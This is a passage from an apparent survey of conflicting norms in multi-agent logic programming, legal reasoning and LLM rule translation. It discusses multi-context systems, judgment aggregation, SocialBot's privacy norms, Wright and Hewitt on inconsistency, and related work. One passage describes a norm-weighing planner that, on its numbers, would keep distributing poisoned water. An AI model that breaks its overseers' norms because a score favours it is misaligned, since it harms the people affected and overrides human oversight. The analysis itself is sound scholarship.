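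The logic gives no reason to prefer any of the four repairs. *Multi-Context Systems* (2021) describes a proposal in which the system picks a repair based on users' stated preferences. Eiter and Weinzierl (2017) develop this kind of approach in *Preference-Based Inconsistency Management in Multi-Context Systems*. In the visit example, someone would still have to decide whether the desk's or the ward's preferences count.

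#### Errors that travel by message

Sometimes the agents reach an equilibrium that is wrong. For example, three agents might divide the work of applying the clinic's rule that permits penicillin only for patients who are definitely not allergic. One of them, the records office, has no information about Omar's allergies.

```
% pharmacy
-allergic(P) :- patient(P), not records:allergic(P).

% ward robot
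permitted(inject(P)) :- pharmacy:(-allergic(P)).
```

The pharmacy has turned "the records don't show an allergy" into "this patient has no allergy". The ward robot can't distinguish the two from the message it receives, so it follows the rule and permits the injection. The system has an equilibrium, so there is no inconsistency to diagnose, and the robot's explanation will correctly cite the pharmacy.

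A contradiction can spread in the same way. If the records office reasons in classical logic from two contradictory entries, explosion means that an agent relying on it will get a yes to every query. The agent's own rules will still look consistent. Both examples are invented, but they require only a database lookup and a program that accepts the result.

### A majority that contradicts itself

Designers could try to avoid these problems by giving every agent the same rules and letting the agents vote when they disagree about the facts. Suppose three care robots share one norm, which is to call a doctor if a resident has fallen and agrees to the call. The robots stood in different places, so they saw and heard different things.

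| | Has the resident fallen? | Does the resident agree to a call? | Is there a duty to call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Robot 2 | yes | no | no |
| Robot 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each robot's answers fit the norm, but the majority's answers don't, because most robots accept each condition and most reject the duty that follows from the two together. Merging the three rule bases and checking them would find no inconsistency, since all three contain the same single norm. Lawyers know this problem from courts with several judges, where majorities can hold that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, but also that the defendant is not liable.

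Each robot has four possible opinions about the two facts, which makes 64 combinations for three robots. Six of them produce the contradiction, so it would occur about 9% of the time if all 64 were equally likely. Robots that watch the same resident should agree more often than that assumption implies.

The political theorist Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They asked for a method of combining judgments with these properties:

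- It works for every combination of consistent individual judgments.
- It gives every voter the same weight.
- It treats all statements alike, so that the same pattern of votes always has the same result.

If a group has to judge two independent statements and their conjunction, no such method always produces a complete and consistent set of judgments. The field of judgment aggregation grew out of this theorem, and much of the research since then has been about which requirement to give up.

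For agents that run logic programs, the easiest requirement to drop is that all statements be treated equally. If the robots vote on the facts and let the program derive the duty, they call the doctor, although two of the three think they should not. If they vote only on the duty, they don't call, and the group has no agreed reason for its decision.

Another option is to accept a statement only if more than two thirds of the agents accept it. This prevents the contradiction in the example. Suppose more than two thirds accept that the resident has fallen, more than two thirds accept that the resident agrees, and more than two thirds accept that there is no duty to call. Then fewer than a third reject each statement, so the agents who reject at least one are fewer than the whole group. At least one agent must therefore accept all three, which no consistent agent can do. The drawback is that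 the group may have no opinion. With three robots, more than two thirds means all three, and the robots disagree about every statement in the table.

A theorem shows that no voting method is perfect, but that doesn't settle which of these methods a nursing home should use. If a missed fall is much worse than an unwanted call, voting on the facts looks better. But robot 2 heard the resident refuse, and under that method the other robots outvote its report.

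### Why nobody can check everything

The problems in the first two examples could be addressed by collecting everyone's rules and running a solver on them. This is a good approach for a hospital that owns all its agents, but it faces several obstacles elsewhere.

Some rules are private. For example, a purchasing agent's rules may include the highest price its owner will pay, which the owner would not want to reveal to the seller's checker. Eiter, Fink and Schüller (2011), in *Approximations for Explanations of Inconsistency in Partially Known Multi-Context Systems*, study how to explain a failure approximately when only part of a system is known. *Multi-Context Systems* also cites a judgment that anticipating every inconsistency at design time is "difficult if not impossible", especially without details of the knowledge bases.

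Agents also come and go. Santos and colleagues describe open systems, in which different people design the agents and each agent follows its own interests. When rules use negation as failure, a consistent group of agents can become inconsistent when one of them leaves. Suppose the hospital has a night guard who forbids all visits, and the desk allows a visit only if neither the ward nor the guard forbids it. While the guard is on duty, the desk allows nothing, the ward has nothing to forbid, and the system is stable. When the guard goes home, the circle between the desk and the ward starts again. So a careful checker has to test every group that might occur, and 20 agents that can each be present or absent form more than a million groups.

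Testing the agents in pairs doesn't solve this problem. The care robot's three norms about the bedside and the door conflict only when taken together, and each might come from a different agent. Any two of those agents could compare their rules and find no conflict.

Finally, the rules and facts may change while the check is running. *Inconsistency Management in Reactive Multi-context Systems* (Brewka, Ellmauthaler and colleagues) extends the theory to contexts that receive a continuous stream of input. Such a system needs a sequence of equilibria and becomes inconsistent when it can't find one. *Intelligent Techniques for Resolving Conflicts of Knowledge in Multi-Agent Decision Support Systems* (Khalil, Abdel-Aziz and colleagues, 2014) adds that each agent's knowledge of the system may be incomplete and out of date, so even recognising a conflict can take a chain of inferences through several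 agents.

A single controller with all the rules would remove some of these obstacles, but many researchers don't want one. In *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, a chapter they have since revised to cover agents based on language models, Boer and Sileno (2018) explain that researchers working on decentralised agents try to avoid a central controller or shared memory because it can make the whole system brittle. They also argue that large systems need a plurality of norms and values to adapt. They find that today's agent software uses surprisingly little of the research on norms for groups of agents, even though a company that lets an agent execute contracts or manage a supply chain is assigning powers and duties.

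Pluralism seems a good reason to let the fire office and the infection office keep their own rules, but it doesn't justify leaving both offices unaware that their rules about the door conflict.

### What agents do at run time

If nobody has found the conflict beforehand, the agents have to deal with it when it arises. Khalil and colleagues distinguish negotiation, where the agents settle the matter themselves, from mediation and arbitration, which bring in a third party. Agents have to accept an arbitrator's decision but not a mediator's. For the isolation room, the hospital could appoint a duty manager as arbitrator. This would end the argument between the desk and the ward, because the arbitrator's answer doesn't depend on what either says next. But arbitration takes too long for a robot at a door during a fire.

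The agent can instead decide for itself which norm to break. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, built a planner in ASP for this purpose and proved that it computes the plans their theory defines. Each goal has a value and each norm has a cost for breaking it. The planner considers all plans that achieve at least one goal, including those that break norms, and chooses one with the highest total. In the example, an agent proposes plans to the people in charge after an earthquake:

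| Goal or norm | Value or cost |
|---|---|
| Run a hospital | 25 |
| Organise a camp for survivors | 18 |
| Do not build a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock | 5 |
| Stop distributing water for 2 time units after detecting poison in it | 10 |

If the agent had to give up the camp to obey both norms, a plan that obeys them and runs only the hospital would score 25, while a plan that breaks both and achieves both goals would score 28. The hospital needs a water supply, so if stopping the water meant losing the hospital, the agent would score higher by continuing to distribute poisoned water, because 25 minus 10 is still positive. The people in charge would presumably reject that plan, and the numbers are only there to illustrate the method. But a robot acting by itself would follow the numbers, and this result is not obvious from the table.

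The agent also checks regularly whether its plan still works. If other agents have changed the situation, or somebody has imposed a new norm, it makes a new plan from the current situation. Replanning handles surprises well but doesn't coordinate the agents, so two agents that each choose their best plan can still keep undoing each other's work, as the desk and the ward do. Shams and colleagues suggest that the results of interactions between agents could themselves become norms, but they don't explore the idea.

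None of these measures prevents the same conflict from recurring. To address this, Li (2014), a doctoral thesis with the same title as the paper on cooperating institutions, turns each detected conflict into a negative example and uses inductive logic programming to revise the norms of chosen institutions until the examples no longer occur. This requires someone with the authority to change the norms, so it would suit the hospital but be useless to the British and Italian companies.

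### Driving rules in two countries

Traffic law is a favourable case for checking in advance, because the rules are public and change slowly. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design*, address a manufacturer that wants to adapt a British self-driving car for the American market. They compared eight rules and gave each one two numbers, one for the country and one for its force. Requirements and prohibitions have force 4, desirable conduct 3, recommendations 2 and permissions 1. Four of the comparisons show how this works:

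| Subject | United Kingdom | United States | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | must drive on the left (4) | must drive on the right (4) | yes |
| Turning at a red light | prohibited (4) | allowed (1) | yes |
| Headlights in poor visibility | recommended (2) | mandatory in some states (4) | no |
| Front number plate | required (4) | not required in some states (1) | no |

The system first compares the force of the rules. The two rules about the side of the road have equal force, so the target country's rule applies and the car drives on the right. At a red light, the British prohibition outranks the American permission, so the car waits.

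Designers can also choose among general policies. "Minimal Adjustment" adopts the higher-priority rules and keeps any of the original country's other rules that don't conflict with them. "Maximum Consistency" follows the highest-ranked country throughout, so if the United States ranks first, the car would turn at the red light. "Caution First" keeps every requirement from both countries that doesn't conflict, so the car has a front number plate even where one isn't required.

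The waiting car breaks no law, but its reason for waiting is strange, since a British prohibition has no force in Ohio. No driver is subject to both countries' rules at the same junction. Only the car's designers need to compare the two rule sets, to decide how much of the software to rewrite. For that purpose, ranking rules by force before country is risky. It happens to work here because both countries put the side of the road in the top category. If the host country only recommended something that the home country prohibited, the car would follow the home country's law while driving in the host country.

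Yu and colleagues claim that their numbers are easier for designers to follow than other ways of ranking rules. This is plausible, because anyone can see where each number came from. But they work through one example and didn't test the system with designers, so the claim remains unproven.

### One person's changing instructions

Norms about privacy are at the other extreme. They come from individuals, who revise them in passing and seldom mention the earlier version. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, built an agent called SocialBot that learns such norms from conversation and keeps a separate store for each person. Unless a person has said otherwise, it treats sharing their information as forbidden. In their examples, a woman called Karli gives instructions about her medical data:

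| First statement | Second statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not share my medical records | You may tell my husband my prescriptions | The husband may know the prescriptions, and the rest stays private |
| You must share my health conditions with my children | Do not share my medical records | Nobody may know, including the children |
| You may share my medical records | Do not tell my husband my prescriptions | The agent may share the records, but not the prescriptions with the husband |
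| You may share my medical records | Do not upset my husband | The agent may share the records unless this would upset the husband |

In the last two rows, the order of the statements makes no difference. In the calculus that the same researchers published in 2024, the later of two conflicting norms prevailed. A specific ban now survives a later general permission, but a later general ban still overrides a specific permission, so the children in the second row lose access whether or not Karli was thinking of them. This asymmetry is easy to defend for medical records, because keeping a secret too long usually does less damage than letting it out.

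Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 artificial dialogues, meant to cover every combination of conflict type, statement and question in their domain. It answered all 1,536 questions correctly. In one dialogue, Plato likes juice and soda. He forbids SocialBot to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then allows it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is that SocialBot can't say.

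The perfect score shows that the program follows its theory. Olson and colleagues supplied the correct answers themselves, so the score doesn't show that the theory correctly describes what people mean when they talk this way. A real Plato might well have intended the second statement as an exception for juice. Olson and colleagues call their evaluation quite limited and are collecting conversations with real users.

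SocialBot also avoids some conflicts because it uses norms only to decide whether it may carry out a plan it already has. It treats every duty as a permission, so it can't face two incompatible duties. For example, when Karli says it *must* inform her children, SocialBot takes this as permission to tell them, but it will never seek them out to do so.

The separate stores keep one person's statements from interfering with another's, but Olson and colleagues acknowledge that SocialBot can't weigh several people's norms against each other. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot consults only Plato's norms. This works as long as each piece of information belongs to one person. If Karli and her husband both have a hereditary illness in the family, and she wants the children to know but he does not, the agent has two sets of instructions for the same conversation, each consistent on its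 own, and no rule for choosing between them.

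## Should every contradiction be removed?

If Karli wants her children to know about the family illness and her husband does not, deleting one parent's instructions would make SocialBot consistent but disregard that parent's wishes. There are three main views on whether a designer should do this. The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright argues that the duties a state enforces must not conflict. The computer scientist Carl Hewitt held that large systems always contain contradictions and should be able to work with them. Some moral philosophers think that people can have two real duties they cannot both fulfil, so a rule base that lists only one of them is wrong.

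### Duties that a state enforces

Kant wrote that a collision of duties is inconceivable, because a duty makes an action necessary and two opposed actions cannot both be necessary. This seems false to Wright as a description of the law, because a stop sign outside a military base, Wright's example, creates such a collision. Wright instead reads Kant's claim as a demand that the duties the state enforces never conflict, even if the law as written does.

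The demand comes from Kant's account of why people need law. Everyone has an equal right to act on their own judgment, so when two people's rights conflict, neither may impose an answer on the other. Only a public authority may settle such disputes, and doing so is the main purpose of law. If a court doesn't decide whether it must punish Kim, the minor who killed someone, both punishing Kim and letting Kim go are wrongful, because no settled rule supports either.

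*Rightful Machines* (Wright 2018), a master's thesis, applies this to self-driving cars. In an online experiment, millions of people judged whom a car with failed brakes should spare, and most preferred to save the young over the old and high-status people over low-status people. Wright considers these answers largely irrelevant, because one group's ethical preferences give it no authority over anyone else. Legal duties should also be easier to program than ethical ones, because whether a contract exists depends on outward facts such as offer and acceptance, while an ethical duty also concerns a person's reasons for acting.

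Wright objects to sceptical reasoning because it gives no ruling on Kim. Paraconsistent logics, and deontic logics that restrict aggregation or inheritance, have a different fault. They accept both duties and limit what follows from them, so nothing forces anyone to change a rule, whereas Wright wants a conflict to prompt a decision.

The longest example is a fatal shooting in self-defence. In simplified notation, with facts that make the shooting both a murder and an act of self-defence, the program is:

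```
forbidden(A) :- murder(A), not qualified(r1, A).
qualified(r1, A) :- act(A), not forbidden(A).

permitted(A) :- self_defence(A), not qualified(r2, A).
qualified(r2, A) :- act(A), not permitted(A).

:- forbidden(A), permitted(A).
ruling :- forbidden(A).
ruling :- permitted(A).
:- not ruling.
```

As in Wright's program for Kim, each norm applies unless it is qualified, and the last line requires a ruling. This leaves two answer sets, one in which the shooting is forbidden and the self-defence rule is qualified, and another in which the shooting is permitted and the murder rule is qualified. Criminal law has long accepted self-defence as a justification, so Wright adds that exception to the murder rule, and only the second answer set remains. He keeps the general condition `not qualified(r1, A)` in the rule so that a later case, such as one about insanity, can qualify it again.

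A ruling on any act satisfies the requirement for a ruling. If the same program also forbids someone to park outside the court, that ban satisfies the requirement even in an answer set that leaves the shooting undecided. A programmer can prevent this by writing a separate constraint for each disputed act.

The program also has no procedure for choosing between the two answer sets. Wright wants the choice to rest on authoritative laws, orders or judgments, which suits a court with months to decide but is much less useful for a car that meets a new conflict at speed, unless somebody has given it a default for such cases. The program cannot check whether its laws are legitimate either. Kant's test is whether a whole people could possibly consent to a law, which rules out a hereditary ruling class. A person has to apply that test before encoding any laws.

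### Systems that stay inconsistent

Wright's method depends on people finding and repairing conflicts faster than new ones appear. Hewitt (2008), in *Formalizing common sense reasoning for scalable inconsistency-robust information integration using Direct Logic*, denies that people can do this in large systems. Different groups write a system's code, its documentation and the descriptions of how people will use it. When the three disagree, the groups negotiate changes to all of them, which creates new inconsistencies that nobody has located yet. Hewitt therefore wants to judge a system by its inconsistency robustness, meaning its "performance in the face of continually pervasive inconsistencies".

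Hewitt's evidence is that the economy depends on software with tens of thousands of known bugs. But a bug need not make a program derive both a statement and its negation. Often it is a mistake of another kind, which gives no reason to change the logic. In a mailing-list exchange quoted by Dennis (2013) in *"Hidden" contradictions*, Timothy Chow asked Hewitt what exactly he meant by an inconsistency in a large software system. The SLEEC rules were repaired, which suggests that people can repair small rule bases, though Hewitt's claim is about systems many times larger.

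Hewitt quotes advice on handling known contradictions from the software researchers Russo, Nuseibeh and Easterbrook. Developers can ignore a contradiction if repairing it would take more effort than the risk justifies, or defer it and flag the parts it affects. They can also change the consistency rule that it breaks, or improve the description without resolving everything. This advice is sensible for a design document but poor for the robot at the hospital's isolation door, which has to do something when the alarm sounds.

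#### Keeping the sources

Hewitt (2009), in *Inconsistency Robustness for Logic Programs*, argues that a system should make contradictions explicit so that people can set out the arguments on each side. In his example, the *New York Times* wrote that Edward Snowden was a whistleblower and the US National Security Agency said that he was not. A logic program can store such claims safely by recording who made them. For the two registers that disagree about Kim's age, this would be:

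```
record(birth_register, minor(kim), true).
record(school_register, minor(kim), false).

disputed(S) :- record(_, S, true), record(_, S, false).
```

The program now contains no contradiction, because both records can exist whatever Kim's age is. A user can see the dispute and ask which register is more reliable. But no rule about minors can use the records until somebody decides when a record counts as a fact.

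Hewitt's larger model for such a system is a scientific community. He and William Kornfeld developed the Scientific Community Model around 1981, with a programming language called Ether in which many processes work at once to propose, support or oppose a claim. It has these features:

- Nobody can withdraw a published claim, but anyone can publish a later one that contradicts it.
- Processes work at the same time, and can use a result whether it appeared before or after they took up the question.
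- Different views coexist, and no central judge decides which is true.
- Processes test claims and try to replace them with better ones.
- The system records where each claim came from.

XAI-LAW does something similar when it keeps both Italian rulings on neck pain and warns the judge that they conflict. But the comparison with science also shows why Wright and Hewitt reach different conclusions. Physicists can use general relativity and quantum mechanics for decades without reconciling them, which is one of Hewitt's examples of inconsistency robustness. Legal systems have a highest court because a defendant needs to know much sooner than that whether the court will punish them.

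#### Catch-22 and the flying Moon

Hewitt also designed Direct Logic, a logic for inconsistent information. Unlike most paraconsistent logics, it keeps disjunctive syllogism and prevents explosion by dropping the step from A to "A or B". Keeping disjunctive syllogism partly answers Wright, because Smith's argument for alternative service needs it. But Direct Logic still allows a contradiction to remain, which is Wright's main complaint.

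His demonstration comes from Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, in which the airman Yossarian is sane. Sane people have to fly missions, and people who have to fly do fly. But anyone who flies is crazy, and crazy people don't have to fly. A sane person who doesn't have to fly doesn't fly. Together, these rules imply both that Yossarian flies and that he doesn't. Direct Logic reports both conclusions, joined by "but", and a user can inspect the argument for each.

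Hewitt adds that in classical logic the same rules lead to the absurd conclusion that the Moon flies an aircraft, and he blames the contradiction. The error is instead that the rules cover everything in the universe when they should cover only airmen. Under one rule, anyone who neither has to fly nor flies is sane, and a background fact states that the Moon does not have to fly. Since anyone sane has to fly, the Moon is not sane. If it did not fly, the first rule would make it sane, so it flies. This argument uses no facts about Yossarian, so it still works if we remove the contradiction by deleting the fact that he is sane. Hewitt writes that Direct Logic avoids the conclusion, but it appears to keep every step the argument uses.

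### The dispute with Kowalski

Hewitt has a stronger case against resolution, the proof method that John Alan Robinson published in 1965 and from which Prolog developed. Its single inference rule derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". To prove a statement, the computer assumes it is false and applies this rule until it reaches a contradiction. If the rule base already contains a contradiction, the computer may find that one instead and wrongly treat the statement as proved.

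A refinement called the set of support strategy reduces this danger by requiring every step to use the assumption or something derived from it. Suppose the rule base contains both entries about Kim's age as plain facts, and a user asks whether Ada owes a fine. The computer assumes that she does not, finds nothing to combine with that assumption, and stops. Kowalski (2014), in *History of Logic Programming*, says the strategy limits a proof to axioms relevant to the theorem.

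Hewitt shows that two queries can defeat it:

1. A user asks whether Kim is a minor or Ada owes a fine. The computer assumes that neither is true. "Kim is not a minor" contradicts the first register, so the query succeeds, and the system saves the result.
2. Another user asks whether Ada owes a fine. The computer assumes that she does not. With the saved result, this implies that Kim is a minor, which contradicts the second register, so the query succeeds.

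This is C. I. Lewis's proof of explosion split between two users, neither of whom has reason to suspect a problem. The attack is valid, but Kowalski's definition of the strategy requires everything outside the set of support to be consistent, and the two registers break that condition. The attack also requires a system that can save an "or" statement as a result. Ordinary Prolog rules conclude one statement at a time, so the British Nationality Act program was never vulnerable to the attack.

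Kowalski also describes how the strategy can keep a database consistent. If the database satisfied its integrity constraints before an update, any new violation must involve the update, so the computer needs to reason only from the new information. This method works well for a clerk who adds one fact to a tested rule base. Hewitt would object that no large rule base starts out consistent.

Hewitt and Kowalski had disagreed about resolution long before this. Hewitt designed Planner at MIT in 1969 so that programmers could specify how the computer should use each piece of knowledge, whereas resolution systems treated all knowledge alike. In 1970 his colleagues Seymour Papert and Gerald Sussman went to Edinburgh, where Kowalski worked, to argue against resolution in person. Hewitt regards Prolog as little more than a restricted version of Planner.

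Kowalski concedes that early resolution systems were very inefficient. Some could derive the same result in *n*! ways from a clause with *n* parts, or more than three million ways when *n* is ten. He and others removed this redundancy, and he argues that searching backwards from a goal then worked much as Planner did. But people could still read the program as a set of logical statements, while Planner "made it difficult to identify the logical component". Kowalski (1979) points to databases as a similar case, in which one component defines the logic of the data and another stores and retrieves it. This argument is strong for norms, because lawyers and conflict checkers both need the meaning of the rules to be separate from how the computer runs them.

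John McCarthy (1987), in *Comments on Carl Hewitt's "Organizational Semantics"*, agreed that combining small theories with contradictory conclusions was a real problem, but disagreed with Hewitt's claim that nonmonotonic logic could not help. If each theory states its rules as defaults, the combined theory can stay consistent by treating more cases as exceptions. McCarthy did not claim that anyone had shown this to work on Hewitt's problems.

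One of those problems concerned a joint bank account. Suppose it holds $100 and its two owners write cheques for $70 and $80. Vladimir Lifschitz suggested axioms under which the new balance cannot be negative and as few cheques as possible are bad. The axioms have two solutions, each with one bad cheque, much as Wright's program has two answer sets.

A bank's computer has to go further and pay one of the cheques, usually the one that arrives first. Hewitt argued that no logic can deduce the order in which messages reach a computer, and therefore that Kowalski was wrong to claim that logic subsumes computation. Whether or not this refutes Kowalski, a program with conflicting norms is in a similar position. It can use logic to list the consistent outcomes, but it needs something outside the logic to select one. First come, first served is a fair way to choose between cheques, but Wright would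 not accept it as a way to choose between statutes.

### Duties that nobody can fulfil together

Wright and Hewitt both treat contradictions as faults in what people have written, though Hewitt doubts that anyone can remove them all. Some philosophers think certain conflicts are part of morality itself. Bas van Fraassen and John Horty developed logics that allow such conflicts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines a genuine dilemma by four conditions: someone has a duty to do each of two things, they can do either one, they cannot do both, and neither duty overrides the other. Plato's example of a borrowed weapon fails the last condition. You ought to return what you borrow, but if the owner has gone mad, the duty to prevent harm clearly comes first.

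The hardest example to dismiss is from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard in a concentration camp tells Sophie that one of her two children will live and that she must choose which. If she refuses, both will die. One rule creates both duties:

```
obligatory(save(C)) :- child_of(sophie, C), in_danger(C).
```

Ranking rules can't help here, because the rule would have to override itself. A programmer could rank the two children instead, but Sophie has no reason to put either one first.

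The rule is consistent in the usual sense. The philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there are possible circumstances in which people can obey all of them. Sophie's rule easily meets this definition, and so do the two statutes in Kim's case. A defence lawyer's duties to keep a client's secrets and to be candid with the court are also consistent, because it is possible that no client ever lies under oath. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that knowing this does not help a lawyer whose client has just lied under oath.

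To get a contradiction, we need further principles. One argument uses aggregation together with the principle that "ought" implies "can":

1. Sophie ought to save her son.
2. Sophie ought to save her daughter.
3. She cannot save both.
4. She ought to save both. (From lines 1 and 2, by aggregation.)
5. She can save both. (From line 4, because "ought" implies "can".)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. Opponents of dilemmas conclude that lines 1 and 2 cannot both be true, while defenders reject one of the principles. E. J. Lemmon gave up "ought implies can", and Bernard Williams and van Fraassen rejected unrestricted aggregation. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, accepts that such conflicts exist but finds Williams's rejection of every use of aggregation too crude. It would rule out Smith's argument for alternative service, which combines two duties that nobody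 disputes.

Another argument uses only inheritance and the axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. If saving the daughter means not saving the son, a duty to save her implies a duty not to save him. A duty to save him as well would then contradict the axiom. These principles are harder to give up. Lemmon himself thought that without the axiom, deontic logic would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

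A logic program contains these principles only if somebody writes them as rules, so a programmer can record both of Sophie's duties without settling any of this. Whether she really has both duties is a philosophical question. *Moral dilemmas* (Nair, 2015) describes an argument from guilt. It claims that guilt is appropriate only if you ought to have acted otherwise, and that in some hard choices guilt is appropriate whatever you do. It follows that in those choices you ought to have done something else, whichever option you took. The weak point is the claim that guilt is appropriate, since people also feel guilty about harm that wasn't their fault. A careful driver who kills a child who ran into the road may feel terrible for years, but few of us would infer that the driver broke a duty.

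#### Guidance for someone who has to act

The main practical objection is that a moral theory should tell people what to do, and "save both" is useless advice to Sophie. A theory can fail to guide by recommending incompatible actions, as the Prolog program for Kim's case does, or by recommending nothing, as a sceptical reasoner does when given the same rules.

Opponents of dilemmas say that Sophie has one duty, to save one child or the other. This is how most people think about similar cases. If two strangers are drowning and you can reach only one, few would say that you did wrong by saving whichever you chose. In ASP, the whole duty fits on one line, which allows exactly one rescue:

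```
{ save(son); save(daughter) } = 1.
```

Defenders of dilemmas can reply that recording duties and choosing an action are separate tasks. A program can list both duties and then choose an action that breaks as few duties as possible, as the taxi's supervisor did in the hurricane. If the rules need to guide action, the programmer can therefore add a way of choosing and keep both duties.

### What this means for a designer

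The hospital would handle the isolation door differently under each view. On Wright's view, someone with authority over both offices would decide which rule gives way in a fire and write the exception into that rule. On Hewitt's view, the hospital would keep both rules in the system, along with the office that issued each and its reasons, and would expect further conflicts elsewhere. A defender of dilemmas would ask whether both duties still apply during the fire, and if so would want the program to record the one the robot breaks.

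These requests are largely compatible. A rule base can store the source of every norm, list the consistent alternatives when norms conflict, and stop the robot from acting on a foreseeable conflict until someone has chosen an alternative. Nobody in this debate defends a program that resolves conflicts by the order of its rules or derives arbitrary conclusions from a contradiction. The robot also needs a default action for unforeseen conflicts, and someone should be responsible for that choice too.

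They still disagree about what to record after the robot opens the door. On Wright's view, the infection rule has an exception for fires, so the robot broke no duty. On the other view, the robot did the right thing but still broke a duty to the patients it exposed. This matters if the hospital has a contrary-to-duty rule that it must test patients whenever someone breaches isolation, because on Wright's view that rule would not apply here. A programmer could make testing depend on the open door instead of the breach, but would first have to notice that the exception stops the testing rule from applying.

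## Can language models write and check such rules?

Writing rules by hand is slow. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports anecdotal figures of four or five pages a day for an experienced coder, with a serious risk of burnout. Many researchers now use a large language model to translate the text into Prolog or a similar language, and a solver to apply the rules and check them for conflicts. The solver works only from the translation, so a mistranslation can create a conflict that the law doesn't contain or hide one that it does.

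### One act under two names

N-Check, the tool for checking SLEEC rules, treats all the names in a set of rules as unrelated, so it can miss conflicts. For example, if a robot must both mute its notifications and send the user a warning when its battery is low, N-Check finds no conflict, because the rules don't specify that a muted robot can't deliver a warning. In an early project, *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to suggest the missing relations between names. A program removed suggestions that contradicted one another, and an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist judged the rest.

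For the nine systems that N-Check had already examined, the model suggested 103 relations, and a majority of the judges accepted 53. With these added, the checker found seven redundant rules and six vacuous conflicts, in which triggering a rule always leads to a breach. The original evaluation had found no vacuous conflicts, so it had missed some. These conflicts aren't necessarily serious, since one example in the paper disappears when a triage robot has ten minutes to examine a patient instead of having to do it at the moment they meet. The judges' review was essential because any of the 50 relations they rejected could have created a false conflict.

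A model that writes the rules itself can cause the same problem. Suppose it translates two clauses of a hospital's policy and chooses a new name each time:

```
obligatory(notify_family(P)) :- critical(P).
forbidden(inform_relatives(P)) :- refused_contact(P).
```

Both rules apply to a patient in critical condition who has refused contact with relatives. A check for actions that are both obligatory and forbidden finds no conflict, because nothing in the program states that the two names stand for the same act. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) uses language models to turn policies into rules and a solver to search for rules that require and forbid the same predicate in overlapping circumstances. That check would also miss this pair unless someone had already merged the names.

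The same mistake in a rule's condition can disable an exception. Suppose the facts include `minor(kim)`, but the homicide rule applies to killers for whom `not is_minor(X)` holds. An ASP solver treats the undefined `is_minor` as false, so it derives that the court punishes Kim.

### Do the generated programs give the right answers?

Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, tested seven models on a simplified hospital insurance policy and nine claims. The models first answered directly, then wrote Prolog for the policy and the claims. In a further test with four models, experts listed the facts that every claim would contain, so the models didn't have to invent a vocabulary. The claims also came ready translated, which made this last test easier. Three of the models took part in all the tests:

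| Model | Direct answers | Prolog without guidance | Prolog with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 88% | 89% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 60% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 63% | 73% |

(The first two figures for o1 are for its preview version.)

Without guidance, six of the seven models did worse when they wrote Prolog than when they answered directly. Many of the programs would not run, and Kant and colleagues had to work out the results by hand. Other programs misstated the policy. The policy excludes injuries from certain activities, such as skydiving, and separately excludes anyone aged 80 or over. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes joined the exclusions with "and", so the rule excluded only people aged 80 or over who were injured in those activities. A check for contradictions would not catch this error. With guidance, o1 scored 95% and 87% on two longer parts of a student health policy, while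 GPT-4o scored 56% and 37%.

When a program fails to run, the user at least knows that something is wrong. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, counted such failures as refusals to answer. Their test has 100 invented tax cases under nine sections of American law, edited to remove ambiguity. In the strictest version, the system answers only if two separately written programs give the same result.

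| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 | one Prolog program | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3 | two programs that agree | 65 | 9 | 26 |
| GPT-5 | direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | one Prolog program | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | two programs that agree | 31 | 5 | 64 |

Prolog reduced the wrong answers for both models, but GPT-5 also gave 23 fewer correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake costs. Jurayj and colleagues used American tax penalties as the cost of wrong answers and charged $270, the average cost of filing a return, for each refusal. By this measure, o3 with one program would cost about $47 per taxpayer. GPT-5 would cost about $299 with direct answers and $123 with one program, so the refusals were worthwhile despite the drop in correct answers.

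*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks about taxes, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals. To answer in Prolog, a model has to translate both the rules and the facts of each case. On a subset chosen for difficulty, the best accuracy in calculating tax was 44.4%. Showing a model some worked programs sometimes helped a lot, and raised o3's accuracy on baggage fees from 18.5% to 90.8%. Stronger models are now available and would probably score higher.

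The kinds of error may matter more than the scores. Many wrong answers came from programs that ran normally. Dou and colleagues examined the cases that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 all failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than nine in ten of these failures came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the most common error was finding the right rule but entering the wrong facts, such as a person's filing status. The benchmark's own reference programs may also contain errors. A model wrote them, and the main test was whether they ran and gave the known answer. A faulty program can pass that test by luck when the answer is yes or no.

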